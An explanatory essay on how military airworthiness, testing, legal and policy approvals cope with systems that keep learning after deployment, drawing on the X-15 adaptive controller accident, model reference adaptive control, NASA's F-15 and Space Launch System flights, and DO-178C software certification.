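# Certifying military systems that continue learning after deployment

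## How weapons are approved and what changes when they keep learning

Military certification is the process by which a responsible authority accepts that a system is fit for service, meaning that it is safe to operate, it works, its use would be lawful and it meets the government's own policy. Armed forces developed these procedures for aircraft, missiles and conventional software. Such equipment ages and breaks, but a ten-year-old missile still runs the guidance program engineers loaded at the factory, unless someone has replaced it and recorded the change.

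Machine learning removes that guarantee. Developers choose a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights or parameters, instead of writing the program's decision rules themselves. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs on many examples come close to the right answers. Technically, this training can continue after the system enters service. Post-deployment learning is any change in a fielded system's behaviour that comes from new data, whether the system updates itself on board or people retrain the model elsewhere. The alternative is a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after approval until someone releases a new version.

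When a system keeps learning after deployment, troops end up using a slightly different version from the one certifiers tested. Someone has to decide whether the approval still holds, and on what evidence.

### Four kinds of approval

A weapon may need up to four approvals before it enters service. Different offices give them, and each office has its own question.

Engineers have to establish the airworthiness of anything that flies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines airworthiness as the ability of an air system configuration to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits, so officials approve only a particular combination of hardware and software. An organisation independent of the programme buying the aircraft assesses it and records its configuration and operating limits. A senior officer or official then accepts the remaining risk and issues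 the approval, which must come before flight. For the rest of the aircraft's life, its owners have to manage, verify and audit changes to the configuration. The military also has a handbook of airworthiness criteria, which engineers should consult especially whenever the system's functional or product baseline changes, according to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards. Civil aviation has its own rules, including the software standard DO-178C, and the department can build its approval on a civil certificate once it has dealt with any differences in configuration and use. Ships, vehicles and munitions go through their own safety certification.

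Test and evaluation consists of trials, before and after fielding, that establish what a system does and how reliably it does it. Developmental testers work alongside the designers and look for limits and defects. Operational testers try the system in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. When the system contains AI, operational testers follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which requires them to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Officials, rather than testers, decide whether to approve a system, and they rely on the testers' reports.

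In a weapons review, government lawyers assess whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully, for example whether they could aim it at soldiers without also hitting nearby civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party but conducts them anyway. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, date the American practice to 1974.

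The last approval is a policy decision, since a government may not want to field a weapon even if it is lawful. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive may soon change because the White House told the Pentagon in mid-2026 to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

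Few systems need all four. An unarmed surveillance drone has to be airworthy but doesn't need a legal weapons review, and a program that proposes targets to headquarters staff doesn't need airworthiness approval. Most systems also need certificates for cybersecurity and for working with other equipment, and changes to a system raise the same problem for these certificates as for the other approvals.

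### Evidence from one version, use of another

Wood and Hamilton point out that the weapons review, the senior review, and test and evaluation all draw on the same evidence. Airworthiness authorities use test results too. That evidence always comes from a particular version of the system, but everyone who later relies on it treats it as evidence about the version in use.

This is reasonable for conventional equipment because people control the configuration and understand the parts. If a mechanic fits a different valve, the record shows it, and an engineer who knows what the valve does can judge whether the earlier tests still apply. But a single update can alter millions of a learning system's weights by tiny amounts, and no engineer can tell from the weights what the aircraft will now do differently. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to the data or the training process can shift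 a model's behaviour significantly. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its manual for operational testers that training is also partly random. Two runs on identical data may produce different models, so even a faithful repeat of an approved training process may not reproduce the approved product.

Certifiers therefore need a re-review trigger, which is the size or kind of change that invalidates an earlier approval. The manual requires each programme manager to write down the criteria that will trigger new testing after fielding, but it lets the programme choose them. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, or to generative AI such as language models, although these are two of the technologies whose changing behaviour is hardest to characterise. The department intends to add both when test procedures mature.

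The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies frequent retraining as a burden on accreditation, the official acceptance of a model for a stated purpose, because someone must judge which revised models need validating again. Programmes normally shrink or disband their test teams once a system is in service, but the guidebook advises keeping and funding those teams when the system has a learned model.

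### How a fielded system can change

Post-deployment learning includes online learning, in which the system changes itself while operating, with no human release step, and field retraining, in which people retrain a model on operational data and send the new version to the system. Only field retraining gives a person the chance to stop a change before it reaches the system.

The oldest kind of self-adjusting military system is the adaptive flight controller, which has no neural network. A flight controller turns the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, and numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts. An adaptive controller changes its own gains in flight. One of the three X-15 rocket planes, which the US Air Force, the Navy and NASA flew in the 1960s, carried one. This is online learning, even though only a few numbers change, because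 they change in response to new data and take effect at once.

A system can also update the weights of a neural network on board. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe a US Navy prototype meant for automatic tracking on aircraft carrier decks, which they have so far tested only on pictures of digits. The software keeps two sets of weights for each image classifier, one in reserve and one that keeps learning from incoming images. The learning set replaces the reserve set if it meets the safety and performance standards, the old set has fallen short of them (or, with another option switched on, merely does worse), and a human supervisor agrees. A setting removes the need for the supervisor's agreement and so lets the same software do online learning, a difference that a certifier could not see from the network's design alone.

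Field retraining is the most familiar arrangement because it resembles an ordinary software update. In June 2025, according to Just Security, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that used on-board computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Suppose engineers collected the images from one such raid, labelled them, retrained the vision model at home and loaded it onto the next batch of drones. This would not be online learning, because no drone would have learned anything in the air. The force would be flying a different weapon from the one it originally tested, but someone would have had the chance to test the new one before it was used.

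In the fourth possibility, a system's behavior changes while its weights stay the same. A language model's output depends on both its weights and its context, which is the text it receives. Context includes instructions, documents that other software has looked up and, in an agent that carries out tasks over many steps, notes saved from earlier work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through a Palantir platform called Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If an agent in that role saved a note whenever a suspected site turned out to be empty, and read its notes the next morning, its target lists would differ from one day to the next, even though its weights would be identical and the model file would pass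 any check.

Any frozen model responds differently to different inputs, but this counts as learning because the same request gets a different answer on Friday than it did on Monday, as a result of what happened in between. If the agent writes its own notes and nobody approves them, that is online learning by the definition above, and rules that cover only retraining will not apply to it. If an officer has to approve each note, the process again includes a human release step.

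Language models add another source of change because their makers replace them, which has little to do with learning in the field. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 that requires adopting the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. The new model may not have learned anything from military data, but the evidence gathered on the old one is as out of date as it would be after retraining.

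### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns from new data can lose earlier abilities, so tests run before the new training may overstate what it can do. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and Goodman and colleagues treat it as one of the main risks of letting a deployed model learn.

The cause lies in the arithmetic of training. A network has no separate compartment for each skill; the same weights serve all of them. Write θ for the weights, and L_new(θ) and L_old(θ) for the model's error on the new and the old data. A training step on the new data moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that reduces the new error fastest:

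θ → θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

To a first approximation, the error on the old data then changes by

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

If both kinds of data move the weights in roughly the same direction, the product of the two gradients is positive and the old error falls as well. If the directions conflict, the product is negative and the old error rises, and it can keep rising step after step because the old data play no part in the calculation. A deck camera whose model trains for a month on night operations could get steadily better at night and worse by day, and a crew working only at night would have no way to notice.

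Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data, if they still have them. They can also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. Both are routine in field retraining but harder on board, though the Navy prototype does carry a stored test set for regression tests. The images that arrive in service have no labels, so the software has to create its own, by grouping similar images or using its most confident guesses as labels. If a label is wrong, the software trains on the error. The lack of labels also means the system cannot directly measure its accuracy on live data, so Goodman and colleagues had to use indirect signs, such as the model's confidence.

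### The case for updating, and the cost of freezing

The obvious remedy is to forbid learning after deployment and freeze the model. This keeps the weights as they were on the day of the test, but the terrain, the weather and the enemy can still change.

Goodman and colleagues trained a classifier on images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, then tested it, without further training, on digits rotated further. Its accuracy was 100% at 10 to 20 degrees but 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The classifier had only 80 training images, and rotated digits are very different from a carrier deck, so these figures do not carry over to any real sensor. They do show that a perfect score close to the training conditions can give no warning of failure further from them.

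Testers call the divergence between tested and fielded performance "drift". The Department of Defense's guidebook lists several causes, including a changed environment, a model that fitted its training data too closely, and frequent software updates. Drift can therefore occur whether or not a system is updated. The approvals assumed that the system would stay the same and that the world would continue to resemble the test conditions. A complete configuration record showing that no weights have changed confirms only the first assumption.

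In war, conditions change partly because an opponent deliberately changes them. Once the other side learns which features a recognition model relies on, it can repaint vehicles, build decoys or move equipment under cover. Wood and Hamilton observe that Ukraine has adapted drones, software and electronic warfare within days, and they see a strong operational case for retraining fielded models on current data from the theatre. But they note that the testing a review requires can take longer than building the next version, so a model's successor may already exist by the time officials approve it. If the review then uncovers a defect, the developer has to rework every later version built on that model.

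This is a good argument for faster review, but less clearly one for less review. Kane and Chaudhry, discussing the 30-day rule for commercial models, argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. A force that updates quickly and tests badly may end up with a current model that nobody uses. Still, anyone who proposes a ban on post-deployment learning has to account for the missions flown with a model that the enemy has already worked out. Learning in service would add little to a controller for an aircraft whose aerodynamics are well known, but it may add a great deal to a classifier of enemy vehicles.

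### Two senses of predictability

People on all sides of this subject say that a weapon must be predictable, but they often mean different things. They can mean knowing how often a system fails, or knowing what it will do in a given situation. We know that a fair coin lands heads half the time, for example, but we can't predict a single toss.

The department's manual requires operational testers to measure accuracy, meaning how often the system performs its tasks correctly. They must separately evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for.

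Testers estimate failure rates from repeated trials. If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%. This result applies only to the version tested and the mix of conditions in the trials. The usual definition of reliability already includes the limit on conditions, and panellists at a discussion summarised by UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, treated technical reliability as a measurable property "under specified conditions". In combat, an enemy can change those conditions. If a model fails in 1% of trials overall but every time a vehicle has netting over its turret, its failure rate in combat depends largely on how often the enemy uses netting.

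To predict what a system will do in a particular case, engineers need some understanding of where it fails. For traditional equipment, they get this from physics. They know that an aircraft's handling will change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that in most cases no comparable theory exists for learned models. These models may perform badly at scattered points throughout the range of normal use, and a test plan that samples evenly and interpolates between the samples will miss those points. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases with adversarial testers who use each result to choose the next test.

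Learning can make a system fail less often while making its failures harder to predict. For example, a recognition model might fail in 50 of 1,000 trials, always in fog. Its crews know this and do not use it in fog, so it rarely fails them in practice. After an update, it fails in only 20 of 1,000 trials, but the failures occur in all weathers for no reason that anyone can find. The overall failure rate, which most test reports put first, has fallen by more than half, yet the crews are worse off because they can no longer prevent most failures by avoiding fog. A regression test that compared only the two averages would have passed the update.

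## Flight controllers that adapt in the air, from the X-15 to NASA's F-15

In June 1959 the US Air Force ordered an adaptive flight controller for the X-15 rocket plane, to test whether such a device could cope with conditions from dense air to the edge of space. Honeywell built the controller, called the MH-96, which adjusted three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. It was installed in the third X-15 and flew 65 times. On the last flight the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot.

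### How the MH-96 set its gains

A control surface works by deflecting air, so the same movement of the tail has a strong effect at high speed in thick air and almost none at 250,000 feet. A gain that suits one condition is wrong for the other. Engineers usually solve this with gain scheduling. They work out good gains for many combinations of speed and altitude, and the controller looks up the right ones in flight. The X-15's MH-96 controller instead found its gains by trial, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes.

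When the pilot moved the stick, a circuit computed how the aircraft should rotate in response. The controller compared this with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the ideal response more closely, up to a critical gain at which the control loop began to oscillate by itself. The MH-96 was designed to keep the gain right at this critical value. A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where instability would first appear, and a gain changer raised the gain when they were weaker than a preset threshold and lowered it when they were stronger.

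The controller first flew in December 1961, and its acceptance tests took seven flights. Engineers fixed the known defects before the fifth, used the last three as the contractual demonstration, and found that the system met its whole specification. Nine pilots then flew it 58 more times. It damped the aircraft's swaying earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. In the simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have managed without it. The handling also stayed the same when technicians added and removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail surface, and coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material.

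A controller that compensates for changes also compensates for faults, which makes them harder to notice. NASA counted ten electronic failures in the 65 flights. The pilots detected one, and maintenance technicians found eight of the other nine on the ground.

The gain was also wrong much of the time. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, calls operation away from the critical gain "the rule rather than the exception", though it adds that pilots usually could not feel it. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some oscillation at the frequency the filter passed, so they drove the gain down even when the loop was far from unstable. Too high a gain was more dangerous. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide an oscillation until it was large, and a big, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask it. The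 gain then climbed past the critical value and the loop went unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, then sustained itself in what is known as a limit cycle. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, saturation in pitch also took away roll control, and on two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

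NASA re-examined the accident almost fifty years later, when it wanted to put an adaptive controller on a rocket. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) tried to determine how the aircraft's systems had failed and how they had interacted with the people involved. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events to the second.

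A B-52 released Major Michael Adams's X-15 at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07 on 15 November 1967. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wing pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The probe had caused no trouble on lower flights. Nobody had tested it for high altitude, because managers did not require environmental tests of equipment they considered irrelevant to flight safety. According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains below the critical value and slowed their recovery.

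Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. He switched his main attitude indicator to a special mode for an experiment and rocked the wings further than planned, and the aircraft began to drift off heading. At the top of the climb, which NASA's *Michael J. Adams* gives as 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. Adams took direct control of the small steering rockets but did not correct the drift. Barshi and colleagues think he was reading the indicator as if it were in its normal mode. The control room had no display of heading. At 10:33:25 the controller told him he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he radioed that he was in a spin.

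The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive at about 118,000 feet. According to NASA, Adams then had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds after the recovery, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the tail surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, less than five minutes after launch.

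### How far the controller was to blame

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. In the thin air at the top of the flight, its gains rose towards that maximum, as they should. During the dive, the air thickened quickly and the control surfaces became far more effective, but the limit cycle kept the gain changer from reducing the gain to match.

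Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. But he was very busy at the time, and a safeguard is weak if it depends on an overloaded pilot remembering a switch. Run-time assurance, in which a separately verified monitor overrides a controller about to leave a safe region, would automate the disengagement. The original accident board put more weight on Adams himself, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

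Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. Their method appears in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the peak and spun, and its adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. When a newer controller replaced the MH-96, the simulated aircraft recovered and finished the manoeuvre. The paper concludes that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

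That claim goes further than the simulation can support. The 80% figure was assumed without flight data, and the telemetry that Thompson and Welsh published points to a different fault, a general lowering of the gains. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin, so it never reached the situation in which the real MH-96 broke up a recovered aircraft. As Dydek and colleagues describe them, the simulated actuators had a limit on how far they could move but not on how fast, although the real surfaces were oscillating at their maximum speed. The result does show that a better adaptation rule can keep working after a large, sudden loss of control on one side, but not what would have happened to Adams.

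The MH-96 poses a problem for certifiers because it could destroy the aircraft while its gains stayed within their built-in minimum and maximum. A gain near the maximum was correct at 250,000 feet but disastrous in the dive. Fixed limits on what the controller could learn would not have prevented this unless they had been tight enough to remove most of its usefulness. The controller could also tolerate changes to the airframe, but not electrical ones. NASA (2015) quotes Orr, who worked on the reanalysis, as saying that people had come to see the X-15 as an operational aircraft and had added modifications without working out how they might interact. The acceptance flights of 1961 and 1962 were good evidence only for an aircraft without an arcing probe in its wing.

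Mathematical analysis could have covered some of what the flights missed. The NASA team explained the limit cycle using describing functions, a technique older than the X-15. It approximates a nonlinear part, such as a saturating actuator, by a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation, so engineers can calculate whether an oscillation will die out or persist. Orr doubted that designers relying on simulation alone would have found the case.

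### An adaptation rule with a proof

The MH-96's designers had a sensible procedure for adjusting the gain, but no proof that the aircraft would stay stable while the gain was changing. From the 1970s, researchers looked for adjustment rules with a proof of stability. The best-known result is model reference adaptive control, which a single variable is enough to illustrate.

Let x be the aircraft's roll rate, u the control signal and r the pilot's command. A dash marks a rate of change over time. Suppose the aircraft obeys

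x' = a·x + u

where a is a fixed number that nobody knows. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable and any small roll grows. The designer chooses a reference model, which describes how the aircraft ought to respond:

xm' = −am·xm + am·r

Here am is positive, so xm settles smoothly at whatever the pilot commands. The controller is

u = −k·x + am·r

and k is the gain it will learn. If k happened to equal k* = a + am, the aircraft would behave exactly like the model. Since a is unknown, so is k*. The controller therefore starts with a guess, measures the error e = x − xm, and updates the gain by

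k' = g·e·x

where g is the learning rate. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, e and x are both positive, k rises, and the controller resists the roll more strongly.

To prove that this works, subtract the model's equation from the aircraft's, which gives e' = −am·e − (k − k*)·x. Then define a quantity V that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

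V is zero only when both errors are zero. Its rate of change is

V' = e·e' + (k − k*)·k'/g = −am·e² − (k − k*)·e·x + (k − k*)·e·x = −am·e²

The update rule was chosen to cancel the two middle terms. The remainder is never positive, so V never grows and both errors stay bounded. If the pilot's command also stays bounded, Barbalat's lemma shows that e goes to zero. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, also covers the stability theory before the controllers.

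The proof holds even if k never reaches k*. If the pilot flies straight and level, x and e are both zero and learning stops, whatever the value of k. Two aircraft with identical software can therefore land with different gains after different flights, both consistent with the proof. A configuration record that listed only the software would not show the difference.

The proof also makes fast learning look attractive. If the aircraft and the model start in the same state, the error cannot exceed the initial error in k divided by the square root of g. For example, if a = 1 and am = 2, then k* is 3. If k starts at 0, the error is at most 3 when g = 1 and at most 0.3 when g = 100.

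Designers usually add a projection operator, which keeps k inside preset limits. In its simplest form, it sets k' to zero whenever k has reached a limit and the update rule would push it further out. The proof still holds if k* lies within the limits, so the designer has to know roughly what range a could take. At the upper limit, for example, the terms no longer cancel but leave −(k − k*)·e·x. This is negative because k is above k* and e·x is positive, so V falls at least as fast as before. Some permitted gains can still be unsafe. With limits of 0 and 10 in the example, any k below 1 leaves the aircraft unstable until adaptation raises k above 1.

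### Why the proof can fail in a real aircraft

The algebra assumes that the designer has the right equation and lacks only the value of *a*. It also assumes that sensors have no noise, that *a* does not change, and that the control surfaces respond instantly and without limit. Real aircraft bend, and their actuators lag. Control engineers call such missing effects unmodelled dynamics. Lavretsky classes them as "non-parametric" uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about a parameter's value.

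In the early 1980s Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that a small modeling error can make an adaptive controller unstable. They designed adaptive controllers for a simple first-order system, much like the example above, and simulated them on the same system with two extra lags. The lags were fast and well damped, the kind a designer would normally ignore. The system was stable at any positive feedback gain without the lags, but with them it became unstable above a gain of about 17.

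The adaptive controllers raised the gain past that value. In one simulation, the command included an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency, the lags delay the response by half a cycle, so a push to the right shows up as a movement to the left, and the update rule changes the gain in the wrong direction. In another simulation, the command was constant and the only disturbance was small and steady. The system appeared to behave well for a long time as the gain crept upwards, then suddenly went unstable.

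The one-variable example shows why the gain creeps up. If the pilot commands zero roll, then xm is zero, e equals x, and the update rule becomes k' = g·x². A square is never negative, so sensor noise raises k and nothing lowers it. This is harmless in the ideal aircraft, where a higher gain only adds stability, but in an aircraft with lags the gain eventually exceeds the stability limit. A larger g, which looked attractive in the proof, makes this happen sooner. The failure is hard to catch in testing because an hour of faultless flying is no evidence about the third hour.

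One remedy is a dead zone, which stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise. Another is a leakage term, which steadily pulls the gain back towards a safe value. With either one, the error is no longer guaranteed to vanish, only to stay small. Projection works if the upper limit on the gain is below the point of instability, but engineers have to measure the lags to know where that point is. Adaptive control was attractive because it seemed to make such detailed knowledge of the aircraft unnecessary.

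### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA tested adaptive neural networks on the NF-15B, an F-15 with small extra surfaces called canards ahead of the wing. The Intelligent Flight Control System programme aimed to help a pilot keep control after damage or a system failure. An early version used a network that engineers had trained on the ground to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamics. Such a network does not change in flight, so testers can check its outputs beforehand, but it contains no information about damage absent from its training data. The second version, which flew in 2006, learned in the air. A conventional controller provided most of the control, and the network added corrections to make the aircraft follow a reference model.

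The learning rule resembles the one in the example. In slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer on the project, each weight changes in proportion to a learning rate, an error signal and an input, with an added leakage term. The pitch network has only seven weights. The design has limits on the weights and dead zones on the signals that drive learning, both protections one would expect from the work of the 1980s.

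NASA used the flight control software to simulate two kinds of failure, and pilots flew each with the network on and off. For the first, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how strongly the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air. Adaptation improved the stability margins, the amount by which conditions can worsen before control is lost, in these flights, which Bosworth describes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. For the second, the software froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, so that a pitch command also rolled the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes formation flights with this fault, which tested whether the network could separate pitch from roll again. NASA engineers later concluded that the adaptive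 system helped little or not at all with control-surface failures and was prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and make the motion worse. They redesigned the controller, and the new version performed significantly better in flight.

A pilot-induced oscillation can occur even when the adaptation rule works as proven, because the proof assumes that the command r stays bounded. A pilot chasing an oscillating aircraft reacts to its latest motion and may make each command larger than the last. The aircraft could then follow its reference model closely while both swing more and more widely. Pilots adapt too, so evidence about the software alone cannot settle how pilot and software will behave together. The formation flights exposed a problem that a test of model tracking could have missed.

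### Adaptive controllers in service

Some simple adaptive controllers entered routine service. Thompson and Welsh were already writing about several in the past tense, and the F-111 strike aircraft had a self-adjusting gain system. These controllers changed a few gains within fixed limits. No controller that trains a neural network in flight is publicly known to have been certified for routine use on a piloted aircraft, and NASA's F-15 remained a research aircraft.

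Researchers have continued to look for ways to make adaptation less fragile. *X-15 in flight*, a photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base, reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School validated a more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, meant for any aircraft with electronic controls. Hovakimyan, who works on adaptive control at the university, separates the speed of adaptation from robustness. Her method lets the controller learn quickly but filters its output, so that rapid corrections do not excite lags and vibrations that the design did not account for. A successful trial at a test pilot school is still far from approval for a fleet, and Hovakimyan still lists verification as a challenge for the field.

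NASA went furthest with the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket for crewed missions, and kept the adaptive part deliberately small. A conventional controller flies the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies that controller's gain by a single factor. It raises the factor when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when the control signal contains unwanted oscillation. NASA justified the addition with a review of launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, which suggested that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with another malfunction. The figure covers all kinds of advanced control, so it is weak evidence for adaptive control specifically.

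In 2013 NASA tried the software on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, used the same aircraft to show that the controller could suppress a structural vibration that had become unstable. The code is fixed and only the factor varies, so engineers can check the code under ordinary software standards such as DO-178C. NASA analysts held the factor at different values and calculated the usual stability margins for each. Because a system can be stable at every fixed gain and still go unstable when the gain changes, they also used a method that allows for a gain changing over time. They then ran large numbers of simulated flights with exaggerated errors in the rocket's assumed properties. These analyses and simulations are feasible for one number, but they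 would be much harder for the seven weights in the F-15's pitch network, and no one knows how to do them for the millions of weights in an image classifier.

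## Aviation software rules and learning in service

NASA could check the Space Launch System's adaptive controller under ordinary software standards because its code is fixed and only one number varies. The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises European law as requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. DO-178C has no legal force of its own, but regulators accept compliance with it as a way to show that software meets this requirement.

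### How fixed software gets approved

Safety engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
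| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

The developer then writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. A high-level requirement might be that a warning sounds if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either below 500 feet or has its flaps set for landing.

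At Levels A to C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, because code with no matching requirement may do something nobody asked for. Testers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Unexecuted code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

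At Level C, one test that sets off the gear warning could be enough, since it may run every statement in the warning's code. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests here. The alarm sounds when the gear is up, the aircraft is low and the flaps are not set. Lowering the gear silences it, and so does climbing above 500 feet with the gear still up. Setting the flaps at that height sets it off again.

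Certifiers rely largely on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software, because flight testing alone cannot practically show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure as one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight in a single aircraft.

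Configuration management keeps that evidence linked to the product. The developer identifies every requirement, source file and test result, freezes them together as a baseline, and archives enough to rebuild the approved program exactly. Nobody may change a baseline without recording the change and getting it approved.

Engineers carry out a change impact analysis for each proposed change. If the landing gear warning should sound below 700 feet instead of 500, for example, the trace links lead from the requirement to one comparison in the code and a few tests. Engineers also look for indirect effects, such as another function that reads the same value or a calculation that now takes longer. They retest whatever the change could affect and keep the old evidence for everything else. If engineers can show that a change to conventional software is small, approving it can therefore take little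 work.

### How military authorities use these rules

US military engineers consult MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria, and tailor the criteria to each aircraft. The handbook has chapters on system safety and on computer systems and software, and it lists military and civil documents that can help show compliance with each criterion. A programme can submit DO-178C evidence to its airworthiness authority, but the handbook does not require every programme to use that standard.

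MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, also covers ships, vehicles and munitions. It rates software on the severity of a possible accident and on how much control the software has. If a failure could kill and nobody could intervene in time, the software gets the highest rating, and engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code as well as test it in depth. Software that only supplies information for an operator to weigh before acting can get a rating low enough that the standard doesn't require analysis of the detailed design and code.

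Retraining changes neither of these ratings. A model that steers a munition has the same authority after an update, and the worst accident it could cause is the same, even if that accident has become much more likely. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to keep tracking hazards after fielding and to account for changes to software, users and missions. But it has no measure of how far a model's behaviour may shift before the earlier safety analysis stops applying.

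### What a frozen network already strains

Tracing software to its requirements is the first step to fail with machine learning. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway detector, which developers train on millions of images because no one can describe in words every way a runway might look through different cameras and in different weather. Training on these images sets the model's weights, but no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Durand and colleagues point out that, to trace a weight, engineers would also have to map the training data to requirements.

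Code coverage can still be measured, but it gives certifiers almost no information about how a neural network will behave. A typical network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Its code has few branches, and its behaviour depends on the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran all of a network's code. A test suite could therefore reach 100% coverage without showing whether the network recognises runways at dusk.

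DO-178C has a category for data that changes what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. Treating a network's weights as such data would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The loss of tracing also weakens change impact analysis. Engineers cannot tell which functions retraining could have affected, so they cannot justify keeping any of the old evidence and have to test the whole model again. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a runway detector is allowed to fail in at most one approach in 10,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, and each new version would need another 30,000.

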